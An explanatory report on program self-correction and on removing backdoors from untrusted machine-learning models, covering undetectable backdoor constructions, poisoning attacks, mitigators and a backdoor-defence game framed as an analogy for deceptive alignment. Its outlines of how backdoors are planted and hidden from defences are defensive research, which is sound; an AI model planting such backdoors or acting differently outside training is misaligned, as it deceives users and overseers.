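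A "yes" answer can also be the harder one to prove. One example is deciding whether x is a square modulo N when the prime factors of N aren't given. A prover can show that x isn't a square by passing a test like the one for graphs with different shapes. The verifier secretly chooses either a random square or x times a random square and sends it, and the prover has to tell which it is. Bellare and Goldwasser point out that, for general N, every known proof that x is a square requires the ability to factor N. They suggest this as a natural candidate for a problem that is harder to prove than to decide.

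If N is a product of two primes, the prover can show that a number is a square by proving that other numbers are not, which is easier. The verifier considers only numbers whose Jacobi symbol, which is easy to compute without the factors, is 1. Among these, the product of two non-squares is a square, and the product of a square and a non-square is a non-square. For N = 15, the relevant numbers are 1, 2, 4 and 8, of which 1 and 4 are squares. To prove that 4 is a square, the prover first shows that 2 isn't one, then shows that 4 · 2 = 8 isn't one either. No similar method is known for satisfiability.

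### Why satisfiability probably has no nonadaptive corrector

Self-correction is harder still. For example, deciding whether a network of n points contains n/2 points that are all joined to one another is NP-complete. In a random network, where each pair is joined with probability 1/2, such a group almost never exists. With 20 points, fewer than one network in 100 million has one. A program that always outputs "no" therefore has a tiny error rate, but its outputs contain no information, so a self-corrector that worked with this program would be solving an NP-complete problem by itself.

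Another distribution might avoid this problem by including more networks whose answer is "yes". Feigenbaum and Fortnow's theorem rules out a large family of correctors whatever the distribution. If any NP-complete problem has a nonadaptive random self-reduction, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level.

The proof shows that such a reduction would provide short certificates for unsatisfiable formulas. Suppose a reduction computes the answer for x from the answers for c random formulas. For each of the c positions, the probability that the random formula is satisfiable is the same for every x of a given length. The verifier can therefore receive these c probabilities in advance, as a short piece of advice for each length.

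The verifier runs the reduction many times with independent random choices and sends all the resulting formulas to a prover. The prover must supply a satisfying assignment for every formula it calls satisfiable, so a dishonest prover can lie only by calling a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Too many such lies would make the number of formulas it calls satisfiable noticeably smaller than the advice predicts.

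Suppose c = 10, the verifier runs the reduction 10,000 times, and 40% of the formulas in each position should be satisfiable. The number of satisfiable formulas in each position will almost always be between 3,800 and 4,200. If the verifier requires at least 3,800 satisfying assignments per position, a dishonest prover can hide at most about 400 satisfiable formulas in each. Even if every lie spoils a different run, at most about 4,000 runs are spoiled across the ten positions. If the reduction makes no errors, the other 6,000 or so give the right answer for x, so the majority answer is correct.

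With enough repetition, one fixed list of random choices works for every x of the same length. If the advice includes that list, the prover's reply is a certificate that x is unsatisfiable. It follows that coNP ⊆ NP/poly, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. This would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

Feigenbaum and Fortnow's argument requires each query to have the same distribution for every x. In 2006, Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan removed that requirement for nonadaptive reductions that must work with every program whose error rate is low enough. For a particular x, such a reduction may query some formulas much more often than they appear under D, the distribution that defines the error rate. But formulas queried at least 100 times as often can make up at most 1% of D. A program that outputs "no" on all of them may still have a low enough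 error rate, so the reduction must work with that program too. The verifier can therefore accept "no" for these formulas and count the satisfiable ones among the rest, using further protocols to tell the two groups apart.

This extension covers nonadaptive self-correctors, as defined at the start of the report. Nareddy and Mishra (2025), in *Recovery Reductions in the Random Noise Model via Group Theory*, note that it applies even if the corrector needs to tolerate only an error rate of one over a polynomial. They also point out that the main gap in these theorems is adaptive procedures, which can choose each query after reading earlier answers. Adaptive reductions are sometimes more powerful, and the procedure that extracts a satisfying assignment is adaptive. The theorems also leave open whether satisfiability has a checker, since a function can have a checker without having a self-corrector.

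### New results in 2025 and 2026

Recent results get around parts of these barriers without removing them. Nareddy and Mishra showed that even if just under half of P's answers to satisfiability questions, chosen at random, are wrong, a polynomial-time procedure can almost certainly recover the right answer for every formula. Renaming the variables doesn't change whether a formula is satisfiable, so the procedure calls P on many renamed copies and takes the majority answer. A formula with too few distinct copies has so much symmetry that the procedure can solve it directly.

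This wouldn't protect against an attacker who chooses which formulas P gets wrong. A formula with 20 variables has at most 2.4 × 10^18 renamed copies, while there are 2^9,120 possible sets of clauses with three different variables each, so an attacker could make P wrong on every copy of one formula and barely change its error rate.

Another approach doesn't use black-box access. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, then every one has an algorithm that takes at most 2^(O(n/log n)) steps on any input of length n. This result doesn't correct a given program, because it assumes good programs for the entire hierarchy. The algorithm's running time is also far from polynomial. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that reaching polynomial time is equivalent to relating two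 versions of a problem about how far programs can compress strings. It also shows that no proof of a polynomial-time result can succeed if its argument would still hold when every program had access to the same arbitrary black box.

The biggest recent advance on satisfiability is an algorithm for solving it that OpenAI released in October 2026. It refutes the exponential-time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slow the problem must be. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time for formulas with n variables and clauses of fixed length as roughly 2 to the power n log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent, which still grows faster than any polynomial. The algorithm also counts satisfying assignments within the same bound, but it doesn't show how to count them in polynomial time using a program that only decides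 satisfiability.

If every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm (P = NP), the hierarchy would collapse completely and users could decide satisfiability themselves. Whether P = NP was still an open question as of December 3, 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Aaronson is 96% confident that P ≠ NP.

| Function class | Checker | Self-corrector | Structure used |
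|---|---|---|---|
| Group homomorphisms, such as remainders | Yes | Yes | f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) |
| Low-degree polynomials over a large enough finite field | Yes, if further identities single out f | Yes | f has low degree along every line |
| Matrix product, inverse, determinant and rank | Yes | Yes | Algebraic identities and random matrices |
| Discrete logarithm | Yes, by computing α^k | Yes, even if P is usually wrong | Multiplying x by α^r shifts the answer by r |
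| Hard enough problems in RNC^i | Yes, in fewer parallel steps | Yes, under a similar condition | P can do part of the tool's own work |
| #P-complete functions | Yes | Yes for the permanent | Sums of low-degree polynomials |
| PSPACE-complete functions | Yes | Yes for some | Polynomial extensions that stay in PSPACE |
| EXP-complete functions | Yes, if P has no memory | Yes for some | Polynomial extensions and separate provers |
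| Satisfiability | "Yes" answers only; "no" is open | No nonadaptive one unless the hierarchy collapses | Fixing one variable at a time |

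## Can a backdoored model be cleaned without finding the backdoor?

A model with a backdoor is accurate on average but wrong on inputs that an attacker has chosen. A self-corrector can repair such a program without locating its errors, but only if the target function has a known structure. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to machine learning, where the user has only examples of the target function, some of which may be mislabeled. They proved that a user can neutralize any backdoor, including one that no test can find, if the true labels are close to one of three kinds of function.

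### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of the IRS, the US tax authority, buying a model that decides which tax returns a human should audit. The model is right about 90% of returns drawn at random, but the company that trained it could have made it approve every return from people on a secret list. The company could also sell tax evaders a tiny change to their returns, such as a different abbreviation in the address, that gets them approved. Neither trick would noticeably change the model's accuracy on random returns.

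Researchers have proposed many ways to detect or remove backdoors, but success against one backdoor is weak evidence of success against another. *TARE* (2026) tested fine-tuning, or further training on clean examples, using the settings from BackdoorBench, a framework for comparing defences. After fine-tuning, the attack still worked 1.5% of the time on BackdoorBench's backdoored models, but 36.9% of the time on models the researchers had backdoored themselves.

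Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test can detect certain backdoors. A malicious trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier so that someone who can only run it has no efficient way to find even one input on which it differs from the original. For certain training methods, no efficient test can tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and the training data.

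Those methods produced networks with a single hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved a similar result for a large class of deep networks, although the first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. Even unlimited computing power hardly helps detect these backdoors, because the backdoored and honest networks have almost the same probability distribution.

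These results assume that the attacker controls the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that an attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to someone else's training data is weaker. If ordinary training can teach a model the hidden condition that triggers the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples of that condition can learn it by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted this reconstruction. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a user who receives a model from a stranger usually has none.

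### What "clean" means

To define a clean model, Goldwasser and colleagues require that the attacker's choices have almost no influence on the model the user ends up with. Defining it by a list of forbidden behaviors is hard, because an attacker can always think of one that isn't on the list.

The user first fixes a clean distribution over models. It may depend on the data but not on the supplied model P. For example, it could be the distribution of models that an honest training run would produce, given its random choices. A mitigator is a randomized procedure that can call P and draw random labelled examples. It must satisfy two conditions for every P whose error rate is at most ε0:

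- **Accuracy:** the new model's error rate is at most ε1, except with negligible probability.
- **Security:** the new model's probability distribution is almost the same as the clean distribution.

"Negligible" means that the probability shrinks faster than 1/s, 1/s² or any other positive power of 1/s as the user raises a security parameter s. The strongest version of the security condition measures the difference between two distributions by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. If this distance is one in a million, the probability of any harmful property, such as approving a particular person's fraudulent returns, is at most one in a million higher for the new model than for a clean one.

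The clean distribution must be chosen before P, and the same one must work for every accurate P. So whether an attacker supplies a model that favours Alice or one that favours Bob, the user ends up with practically the same distribution of models.

Under the definition, a mitigated model may still give wrong answers on some inputs, as honestly trained models do, but the attacker can't choose which inputs.

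These guarantees depend on P being accurate and on the true labels having the right structure. The user can measure P's accuracy with on the order of 1/ε0² labelled examples, without trusting the attacker. The user usually has to assume the structure of the labels. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable, because an attacker who supplies the model has no control over how incomes relate to fraud. If the assumption is false, the mitigator may fail to remove the backdoor.

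A trivial mitigator discards P and trains a new model. A useful one must use fewer resources than that, which is impossible for some kinds of data, as the next section explains. P can help because the user can run it on chosen inputs, while labelled examples arrive at random. For instance, cryptographers assume that no efficient method can learn a linear function on bit strings from random examples if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, but it is easy to learn the function with a program that computes it correctly on most inputs.

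A global mitigator produces a complete new model, while a local one produces only the label for a single input x*, which can take much less work.

### Yes-or-no labels with large Fourier coefficients

The global mitigator of Goldwasser and colleagues is for yes-or-no functions of n bits. As in the analysis of the linearity test, the answers are written as +1 and −1, and every function is a sum of linear functions χ_S, one for each set S of bit positions, each multiplied by a Fourier coefficient. A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero coefficient is at least τ in absolute value. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so a τ-heavy function has at most 1/τ² nonzero coefficients.

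The mitigator first calls P to find out which coefficients are large. It then ignores P's values for them and estimates each one from clean labelled examples by averaging χ_S(x) times the label.

There are 2^n coefficients, far too many to check individually. The mitigator finds the large ones with an algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989. One version works like a search that repeatedly splits the sets into smaller groups:

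1. Start with all 2^n sets in one group.
2. Split each group in two, according to whether a set contains the first position.
3. Estimate the sum of the squared coefficients in each new group, and drop any group whose sum is too small to include a large coefficient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each further position, until every remaining group is a single set.

Because the squares add up to 1, only a few groups can survive each round. To estimate a group's sum, the algorithm calls P on pairs of inputs that agree on all the positions it hasn't reached yet and are independently random on the others. Random labelled examples almost never contain such pairs, so the user needs P for this stage.

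Suppose the inputs have 1,000 bits, and the true label is "yes" only when bits 17 and 402 are both 1. This function has four nonzero coefficients, for the empty set, {17}, {402} and {17, 402}, and each is 1/2 in size. Suppose an attacker picks 1% of the inputs, and P is wrong on exactly those. Changing a share δ of the answers moves each coefficient by at most 2δ, which is 0.02 here. So P's coefficients for the four sets are at least 0.48 in size, and the rest are at most 0.02. The search therefore returns the same four sets whichever inputs the attacker picked.

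The user now needs about 800 labelled examples to estimate all four coefficients to within 0.2, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of failure. On every input, the four true terms add up to +1 or −1. The four errors add up to at most 0.8, so the estimated sum has the right sign. The new model is therefore right on every input, and it depends on P only through a list that any accurate P would have given.

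The proof for all τ-heavy functions uses the same argument. If P is accurate enough, the list contains exactly the nonzero coefficients of the structured function, no matter who made P. The new model then depends only on that list and the clean examples, so its distribution is almost the same for every sufficiently accurate P, as the definition requires.

Mitigation takes less computation than learning from scratch when the labels follow a function of degree at most log2 n. For n = 1,024 the limit is 10, which covers every decision tree that reads at most ten bits of any input and every function that depends on only ten of the 1,024 bits. All functions of degree at most log2 n are 2/n-heavy, so the mitigator runs in time polynomial in n. The standard method for learning them from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, or around 10^30 for n = 1,024. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time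 method exists.

The theorem requires P's error rate to be at most (τ/12)², or about one error in 38 million inputs for n = 1,024. This limit comes from a more general result about numerical labels and is stricter than necessary for yes-or-no answers. By the 2δ rule above, the list is right if P and the structured function each disagree with the labels on at most τ/12 of inputs, or about one in 6,100. The number of labelled examples needed grows in proportion to 1/τ², which is about 262,000 here, and also increases as the user demands more accuracy.

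### Linear functions of real numbers

Now suppose P predicts a number, such as a price, from n measurements, and the true values are close to a linear function h, a weighted sum of the measurements plus a constant. The inputs are spread uniformly over a convex set, one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. To keep the scale fixed, the set must lie within a ball of radius 1.

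The classical corrector splits x* into a random u and the remainder x* − u. This doesn't work here because in a ball the remainder isn't uniform and may not be a valid input. If x* is on the surface of a 784-dimensional ball and u is a random point in the ball, the chance that x* − u is also in the ball is less than one in 10^48. In sets where the remainder is valid more often, where it tends to land still depends on x*, so an attacker who wants to corrupt the answer for x* can put errors there.

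The local mitigator draws two points on a line through x* instead:

1. Draw x uniformly from the set. Follow the line from x* through x to the boundary, and let t be its length.
2. Draw a random number v between 0 and 1, and let x′ be the point on this line at distance t·v^(1/n) from x*.
3. Call P on x and x′, draw the straight line through the two outputs, and read off its value at x*.
4. Repeat many times, skip the pairs that are too close together, and return the median of the estimates.

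For example, suppose P returns 7 at distance 0.8 from x* and 5.5 at distance 0.5. The output falls by 1.5 over a distance of 0.3, which is 5 per unit of distance, so the estimate at x* is 5.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 3.

Each of the two points is uniform on its own. To see why x′ is uniform, we can divide the set into very thin cones with their tips at x*. In a cone of length t, the share of the volume within distance r of the tip is (r/t)^n. If r is the distance from the tip to a uniformly random point in the cone, this share is uniform between 0 and 1. Step 2 draws a share v from this distribution and converts it to a distance, so x′ has the right distribution within its cone. The cone is also chosen with the right probability, because it is the cone that contains x, and x is uniform.

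Picking x′ uniformly along the line would be a mistake. If x* is the centre of a ball, half of the points chosen that way would be within half a radius of x*, a region that contains only 1/2^n of the ball's volume. An attacker could corrupt that whole region without any measurable loss of accuracy.

The median protects against large errors. A single corrupted output can be off by any amount and distort an average, but the median stays within the range of the good estimates as long as they are the majority. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at most 1% of P's outputs, and at most 1% of h's, are far from the label. At least one pair in eight is far enough apart to keep, and at most 32% of the kept pairs are likely to involve a large error. With 320s pairs, the chance that the median fails is at most 4e^(−s). Setting s = 16 brings the failure rate below one in a million. The mitigator then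 makes 10,240 calls to P for each prediction, whatever n is, and uses no labelled examples.

Small errors are a bigger problem. In 784 dimensions, nearly all the volume is close to the boundary, so the middle half of random points lie between 99.82% and 99.96% of the way along their lines. The two points are therefore usually very close together and far from x*. If their distances from x* are 99.96% and 99.82% of t, and P is slightly too high at one and slightly too low at the other, extrapolating from these two values to x* multiplies the error by about 1,400.

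The theorem allows the error to grow by a factor of 20n. To guarantee a prediction within δ of h(x*), P and h must both be within δ/(20n) of the label on at least 99% of inputs. When n = 784, a guarantee of ±0.1 requires P to be accurate to about ±0.0000064. The 16-bit number formats common in AI can't represent values near 1 that precisely.

The saving in labels is also modest at this size. The user still needs labelled examples to check P's accuracy, and the number needed is the same for any n. If P is precise enough on all 300 random examples, its rate of larger errors is below 1% with 95% confidence. But 785 examples with exact labels determine a linear function of 784 inputs, so a user who had them could solve for h directly. The advantage grows with n and is larger when labels are expensive or calls to P are cheap.

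Within the ±δ range, the attacker can still control the prediction. If a bank rejects loans above a risk score of 0.5, and the true score is 0.45, an error of 0.1 could change the decision. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to limit this by rounding the prediction to a randomly shifted grid, so that a small change in the prediction usually doesn't change the rounded value. However, limiting the attacker to a 5% chance of changing the rounded value weakens the guarantee from ±0.1 to ±2.1.

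### A slower growth of error

Goldwasser and colleagues improved the linear mitigator for the case where the labels have benign noise, meaning that each label is h(x) plus a random amount that doesn't depend on x, is rarely large, and is as likely to be positive as negative. P can still be malicious.

The improved version takes the value at x from a labelled example and calls P only on x′. If P is wrong at x′, the estimate at x* shifts. But x and x′ have the same distribution, so the mitigator can compare P with the labels on other random examples and calculate shifts with the same distribution as those in the estimates. Subtracting one of these calculated shifts from each estimate leaves errors that are symmetric around zero. The mitigator then divides the estimates into batches, takes the median of each batch to remove outliers, and averages the medians. The expected prediction is exactly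 h(x*), so an attacker can make predictions more variable but can't push them consistently up or down.

With this method, a model that is accurate to δ/n gives predictions within δ/n^(1/10), using about √n · ln n labelled examples and twice as many calls. The error therefore grows by a factor of n^0.9 instead of 20n. But with the constants in the proof, the theorem holds only when n is above 10^51. At n = 784, the proof's upper limit on the probability of failure is about 3.9, so it guarantees nothing. The result shows that error doesn't have to grow in proportion to n, but at realistic sizes the ±0.0000064 requirement still applies.

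### Polynomials

For a polynomial h of degree d, the mitigator adapts Lipton's corrector from finite fields to the real numbers. It draws x as before, then repeats step 2 to draw d more points on the same line, so each of the d + 1 points is uniform. It interpolates P's outputs at these points to get a value at distance zero, and returns the median of these values over many lines.

An output in a finite field is either right or wrong, but real-valued outputs are nearly always slightly off, and interpolation makes these errors larger. To guarantee accuracy within ±δ, P must be accurate to within δ/(4(80nd²)^d) on all but a 1/(20d) fraction of inputs.

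The table gives the requirements for 784 inputs, a guarantee of ±0.1 and a failure rate below one in a million. The first row uses the theorem for linear functions.

| Degree | Accuracy P needs | Share of larger errors allowed | Calls per prediction | Coefficients to learn afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 × 10^−6 | 1% | 10,240 | 785 |
| 2 | 4.0 × 10^−13 | 2.5% | 8,292 | 308,505 |
| 3 | 1.4 × 10^−19 | 1.7% | 11,056 | 80,931,145 |

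Mitigation is attractive because it needs only enough labelled examples to check P's accuracy, whereas learning a general polynomial of degree 3 from scratch would take about 81 million (last column). However, mitigation requires P to be very accurate (second column). Ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are about 2 × 10^−16 apart, so a program that uses them can't be accurate enough for degree 3.

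Some growth in the error is unavoidable, though better analysis might improve these constants. Let h be either the function that is always 0 or the function 1 − |x|², where |x| is the distance from the centre of the 784-dimensional ball. About 98% of the ball's points are close enough to the surface that 1 − |x|² is below 0.01. If P always returns 0, it is therefore accurate to within 0.01 on about 98% of inputs in both cases. At the centre, one function is 0 and the other is 1. A procedure that only calls P can't distinguish the two cases, so its answer at the centre must be off by at least 0.5 in one of them. Goldwasser and colleagues use functions of this kind to prove that errors must grow by a factor of at least about n^(d/4) if the prediction has to be close to the true polynomial.

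### Comparison with randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is an older defence that also treats the model as a black box. It runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and combines the outputs. It works well against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make an honestly trained model fail, because the model still gives the right output for most of the points around such an input.

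An attacker who built the model can make all of those points wrong. In a 784-dimensional ball, a smaller ball with a tenth of the radius contains one part in 10^784 of the volume. The attacker could corrupt every point in such a region around x* without affecting the measured accuracy, and smoothing would then return the attacker's answer with high confidence. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues includes a smoothing defence that works only if the user knows how far the attacker has to move an input to trigger the backdoor. They warn that an attacker who knows how much noise the user will add can prepare a larger change.

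The mitigators in the 2024 paper avoid this problem because each point they query has the same distribution as an ordinary input, wherever x* is. As with the classical correctors, changing one of their answers would require errors on a noticeable share of all inputs, which the accuracy check would reveal. However, the linear and polynomial mitigators assume that one formula for the labels holds across the whole set of inputs. This is a much stronger assumption than smoothing makes, which is only that the right answer stays the same for small changes to the input, as is often true of photographs.

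### No tests on trained networks yet

Goldwasser and colleagues proved theorems but reported no experiments, and nobody appears to have tried their mitigators on a trained network since. They call their results preliminary evidence and name finding other suitable families of data as a central open problem.

The input distribution would be an obstacle to any such experiment. All three constructions assume that inputs are uniform, either over all bit strings or over a convex set, and that P is accurate on those inputs. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, but an image of 784 uniformly random pixels looks like static. It has no true label, and a network trained on digits could return anything for it. Cleaning a digit classifier this way would require a method for turning a given picture of a digit into random pictures of digits, and a rule for working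 out the original label from their labels.

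## When does cleaning an untrusted model fail?

The mitigators in the previous section need uniformly distributed inputs and labels close to a simple formula. Better methods may relax some of these conditions, but not all. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no mitigator can save work on every kind of data, and that for some labels, cleaning a model P takes as much work as training a new one. Other researchers have studied what changes if the defender can read the model's code, or if the attacker can't choose which input to corrupt.

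### Inputs with an arbitrary distribution

A mitigator can call P on inputs of its choice, which is an advantage over learning only from labelled examples. In 2009, Vitaly Feldman proved that such calls barely help if a learning method has to work for every distribution of inputs. His theorem is about agnostic learning, in which the labels may follow any function and the learner has to find a model nearly as accurate as the best one in a given class.

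Suppose a method A learns in this way from random examples and from queries, which return the label of any input A picks. The following procedure does the same job without queries:

1. Draw a large random sample of labelled examples.
2. Run A, and whenever it asks for a random example, pick one from the sample.
3. When A queries an input in the sample, return its label. For any other input, return 0.
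4. Output the model that A produces.

The labels made up in step 3 do no harm, because inputs outside the sample never occur in the simulation and their labels don't affect accuracy. A has to work for every distribution and every labelling, so it will produce a model that does well on the sample. If the sample is large enough, the model will do almost as well on the full distribution. The sample size needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

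Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to mitigation by considering a P that is right on every input. Calling P is the same as querying the true labels, so a mitigator that works for every distribution can't be much faster than learning from examples. They note that a method that reads P's code might still be faster.

The barrier doesn't apply to methods designed for uniform inputs, because the simulation runs A on a small sample that is far from uniform, and such a method doesn't have to work there. This makes a large difference for noisy parities, which are linear functions on bit strings with some wrong labels. Suppose strings have 1,000 bits, and f returns 1 when an odd number of the bits in a secret set S are ones. To find out whether bit 17 is in S, the user draws a random string, flips bit 17, and compares P's outputs on the two strings. The value of f changes exactly when bit 17 is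 in S.

Both strings are uniformly random, so if P is wrong on 1% of inputs, the comparison is wrong at most 2% of the time. The user can repeat this for every bit of 11 random strings and take a majority vote for each position. This takes 11,011 calls and recovers all of S with a chance of failure below one in 10,000.

Random examples can't replace these calls, because even a million of them will almost never include two strings that differ in one position. In the simulation, step 3 would return 0 for nearly every flipped string, making the comparisons worthless. Cryptographers assume no other efficient method works with noisy examples either.

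### Labels with no pattern

Even when inputs are uniform, cleaning a model requires structure in the labels. If each input's label were set by a separate coin flip, one label would give no information about any other, so a mitigator could only store the labels it has seen and guess the rest.

There are 1,048,576 possible inputs of 20 bits. A mitigator that uses 100,000 labelled examples and 100,000 calls to P learns at most 200,000 labels. It has to guess the other 81% and gets half of them wrong, so the new model has an error rate of about 40%, even if P is always right. Someone without P could fill a table of the same size from about 222,000 labelled examples. The extra 22,000 are needed because some inputs are repeated. In general, Goldwasser and colleagues show that about two examples are enough to replace each example or call the mitigator uses, provided that the number of examples and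 the number of calls are each at most a quarter of the number of inputs.

This comparison counts a call to P as equal to a labelled example, although calls are usually much easier to get. More calls wouldn't help with these labels, though, because the mitigator could only copy P's answers into the table, including any that the attacker had corrupted. The bound favours the mitigator because it requires only accuracy and ignores security.

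No useful task has labels as irregular as coin flips, since nobody could learn to predict them. Real data falls somewhere between coin flips and exact formulas, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't know a general condition that determines when mitigation is possible.

### Polynomials that differ near the centre

The mitigator for polynomials multiplies P's errors by a factor that grows quickly with the degree. The earlier example of 1 − |x|² showed that some growth is unavoidable when a procedure can only call P. The same argument gives a stronger bound for higher degrees.

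For an even degree d, let h0 be 0 everywhere on the n-dimensional ball of radius 1, and let h1(x) = (1 − |x|²)^(d/2). h1 is 1 at the centre, but it exceeds 1/n^(d/4) only where 1 − |x|² is above 1/√n. These points form a smaller ball that contains a fraction (1 − 1/√n)^(n/2) of the volume. When n = 784, this fraction is below one in a million.

If P returns 0 on every input, a procedure that only calls P must again be off by at least 1/2 at the centre for one of the two functions. The table compares this unavoidable growth in error with the growth that the mitigator's theorem allows, for 784 inputs:

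| Degree | P's error if the truth is h1, on all but one in a million inputs | Unavoidable growth | Growth in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.036 | 14 | 2.5 × 10^11 |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 392 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 0.000046 | 10,976 | 5.3 × 10^38 |

The gap between the last two columns is enormous, so there may be much better mitigators. Goldwasser and colleagues add that this kind of growth would still be needed even with access to random labelled examples.

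The lower bound assumes that the answer must be close to the true value. The definition of a clean model requires only that the answer be close to one that doesn't depend on which accurate P the attacker supplied. A procedure that returned 0 at the centre in both cases could meet that definition, although the true value might be 1. The bound therefore doesn't rule out removing the attacker's influence with less growth in error, but the user would then have no guarantee that the answer for a particular input is right.

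### A random trigger and visible code

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, do require the right answer, but they restrict the attacker in a different way. They define a game for yes-or-no functions from a class F:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger x*.
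3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, and on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a new random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to decide which.

The defender sees the function's full code and can use it to label random inputs, but gets no true labels. As there are only two possible labels, a defender who recognises the trigger also knows the right answer. The assumptions differ from those for mitigators in almost every respect:

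| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data distribution and true function | Nature chooses them from a known family | The attacker chooses them |
| Input to protect | The attacker chooses it | Random, drawn after the attacker fixes f |
| Noise in the labels | Allowed | None |
| Access to the model | Black-box calls | Full code |
| True labelled examples | Available, and some mitigators use them | None |
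| Goal | An answer the attacker can't influence | Recognise the trigger |

The order of the first two steps is essential. Suppose every function in F returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* in advance could remove a backdoor instead of adding one, by choosing an f that returns 1 at x* and an f* that returns 1 at some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with a single 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it had.

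If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and v, the VC dimension of F. The defender can win with probability close to 1 if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/v. The limit is 1/v because the attacker can restrict itself to v inputs that F can label in every possible way. If f labels them at random and f* reverses the label of x*, then f* also looks like a random labelling.

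When ε is smaller, the defender can use the supplied function to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, train a new function on them, and get its prediction for the suspicious input. The chance that this sample includes any input where f and f* differ is at most 1/5, so the backdoor usually doesn't affect the new function. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the supplied function's answer. With v = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, 2,000 repetitions with 200,000 inputs each are enough for the defender to win about 98.5% of the time.

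The general training method in this proof takes exponential time. If an efficient learning method exists for F, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

Defence is sometimes much easier than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree reads one bit at a time and follows branches until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If inputs are uniform and the tree isn't too large, the defender only needs to count the bits the tree reads and reject the input if the count is high. Suppose f and f* disagree on x*, where f reads a bits and f* reads b bits. Every input that matches x* in these positions reaches the same two leaves, so f and f* differ on at least a share 1/2^(a+b) of inputs. If they can differ on at most a share ε = 1/2^60, then a + b must be at least 60, so at least one of the trees reads 30 bits or more of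 x*.

If the tree f has 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more with probability at most 1,000/2^30, which is less than one in a million. The defender therefore rejects any input for which the supplied tree reads at least 30 bits. This check requires running the tree once and needs no examples.

This defence inspects how the model reaches its answer, and it is hard to extend to other kinds of program. For logical formulas, rejecting inputs that produce unusual combinations of values inside the formula can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a formula that has a backdoor on a single input, even though every combination at every step occurs at least one time in eight.

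For general programs, efficient defence is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Christiano and colleagues use an obfuscator to prove this for polynomial-size circuits. The obfuscator rewrites a circuit so that no efficient test can identify which of several circuits with the same behaviour it came from. The attacker starts with a circuit whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone without a secret key. To add the backdoor, the attacker replaces the key with one that works everywhere except at x*, writes the wrong output for x* into the circuit, and obfuscates the result. Without the original key, the right output for x* looks like a coin flip, so an efficient defender can't tell that the attacker reversed it. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, since the two functions differ on only one input in 2^n.

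Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when there are signs that it is in training and to behave differently otherwise. They point out that the analogy is imperfect because nothing forces such a system's trigger to be random. Defences that train new models are also less convincing here, because a similar training process caused the problem. They find defences that inspect a model's computation more promising, but have few examples. A defender might also be able to use the training data and records of the training process, which their game doesn't provide.

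### Can the user test the assumptions about the data?

The user usually has to assume that the labels have the right structure, but a self-tester can sometimes help. Suppose inputs are uniform bit strings and P passes 459 rounds of the linearity test. P then very probably differs from some linear function on at most 1% of inputs. If labelled examples also show that P is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, the labels differ from that linear function on at most 2%. The attacker can't fake this result because the user measures both quantities directly. For linear functions of real numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2018 method by Weihao Kong and Gregory Valiant that works under certain assumptions.

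The distribution of the inputs is harder to test. A tester needs on the order of 2^(n/2)/γ² examples to distinguish uniform n-bit strings from every distribution at total variation distance at least γ. For n = 100 and γ = 0.1, that is about 10^17 examples. No finite number of examples is enough to test, in the same sense, whether measurements follow a Gaussian distribution.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, showed that a less demanding test can be enough. They design a tester and a learner together. The tester must usually accept if the inputs have the assumed distribution. For any other distribution, it must be unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner then produces a poor model. The tester can therefore ignore departures from the assumed distribution that don't harm the learner.

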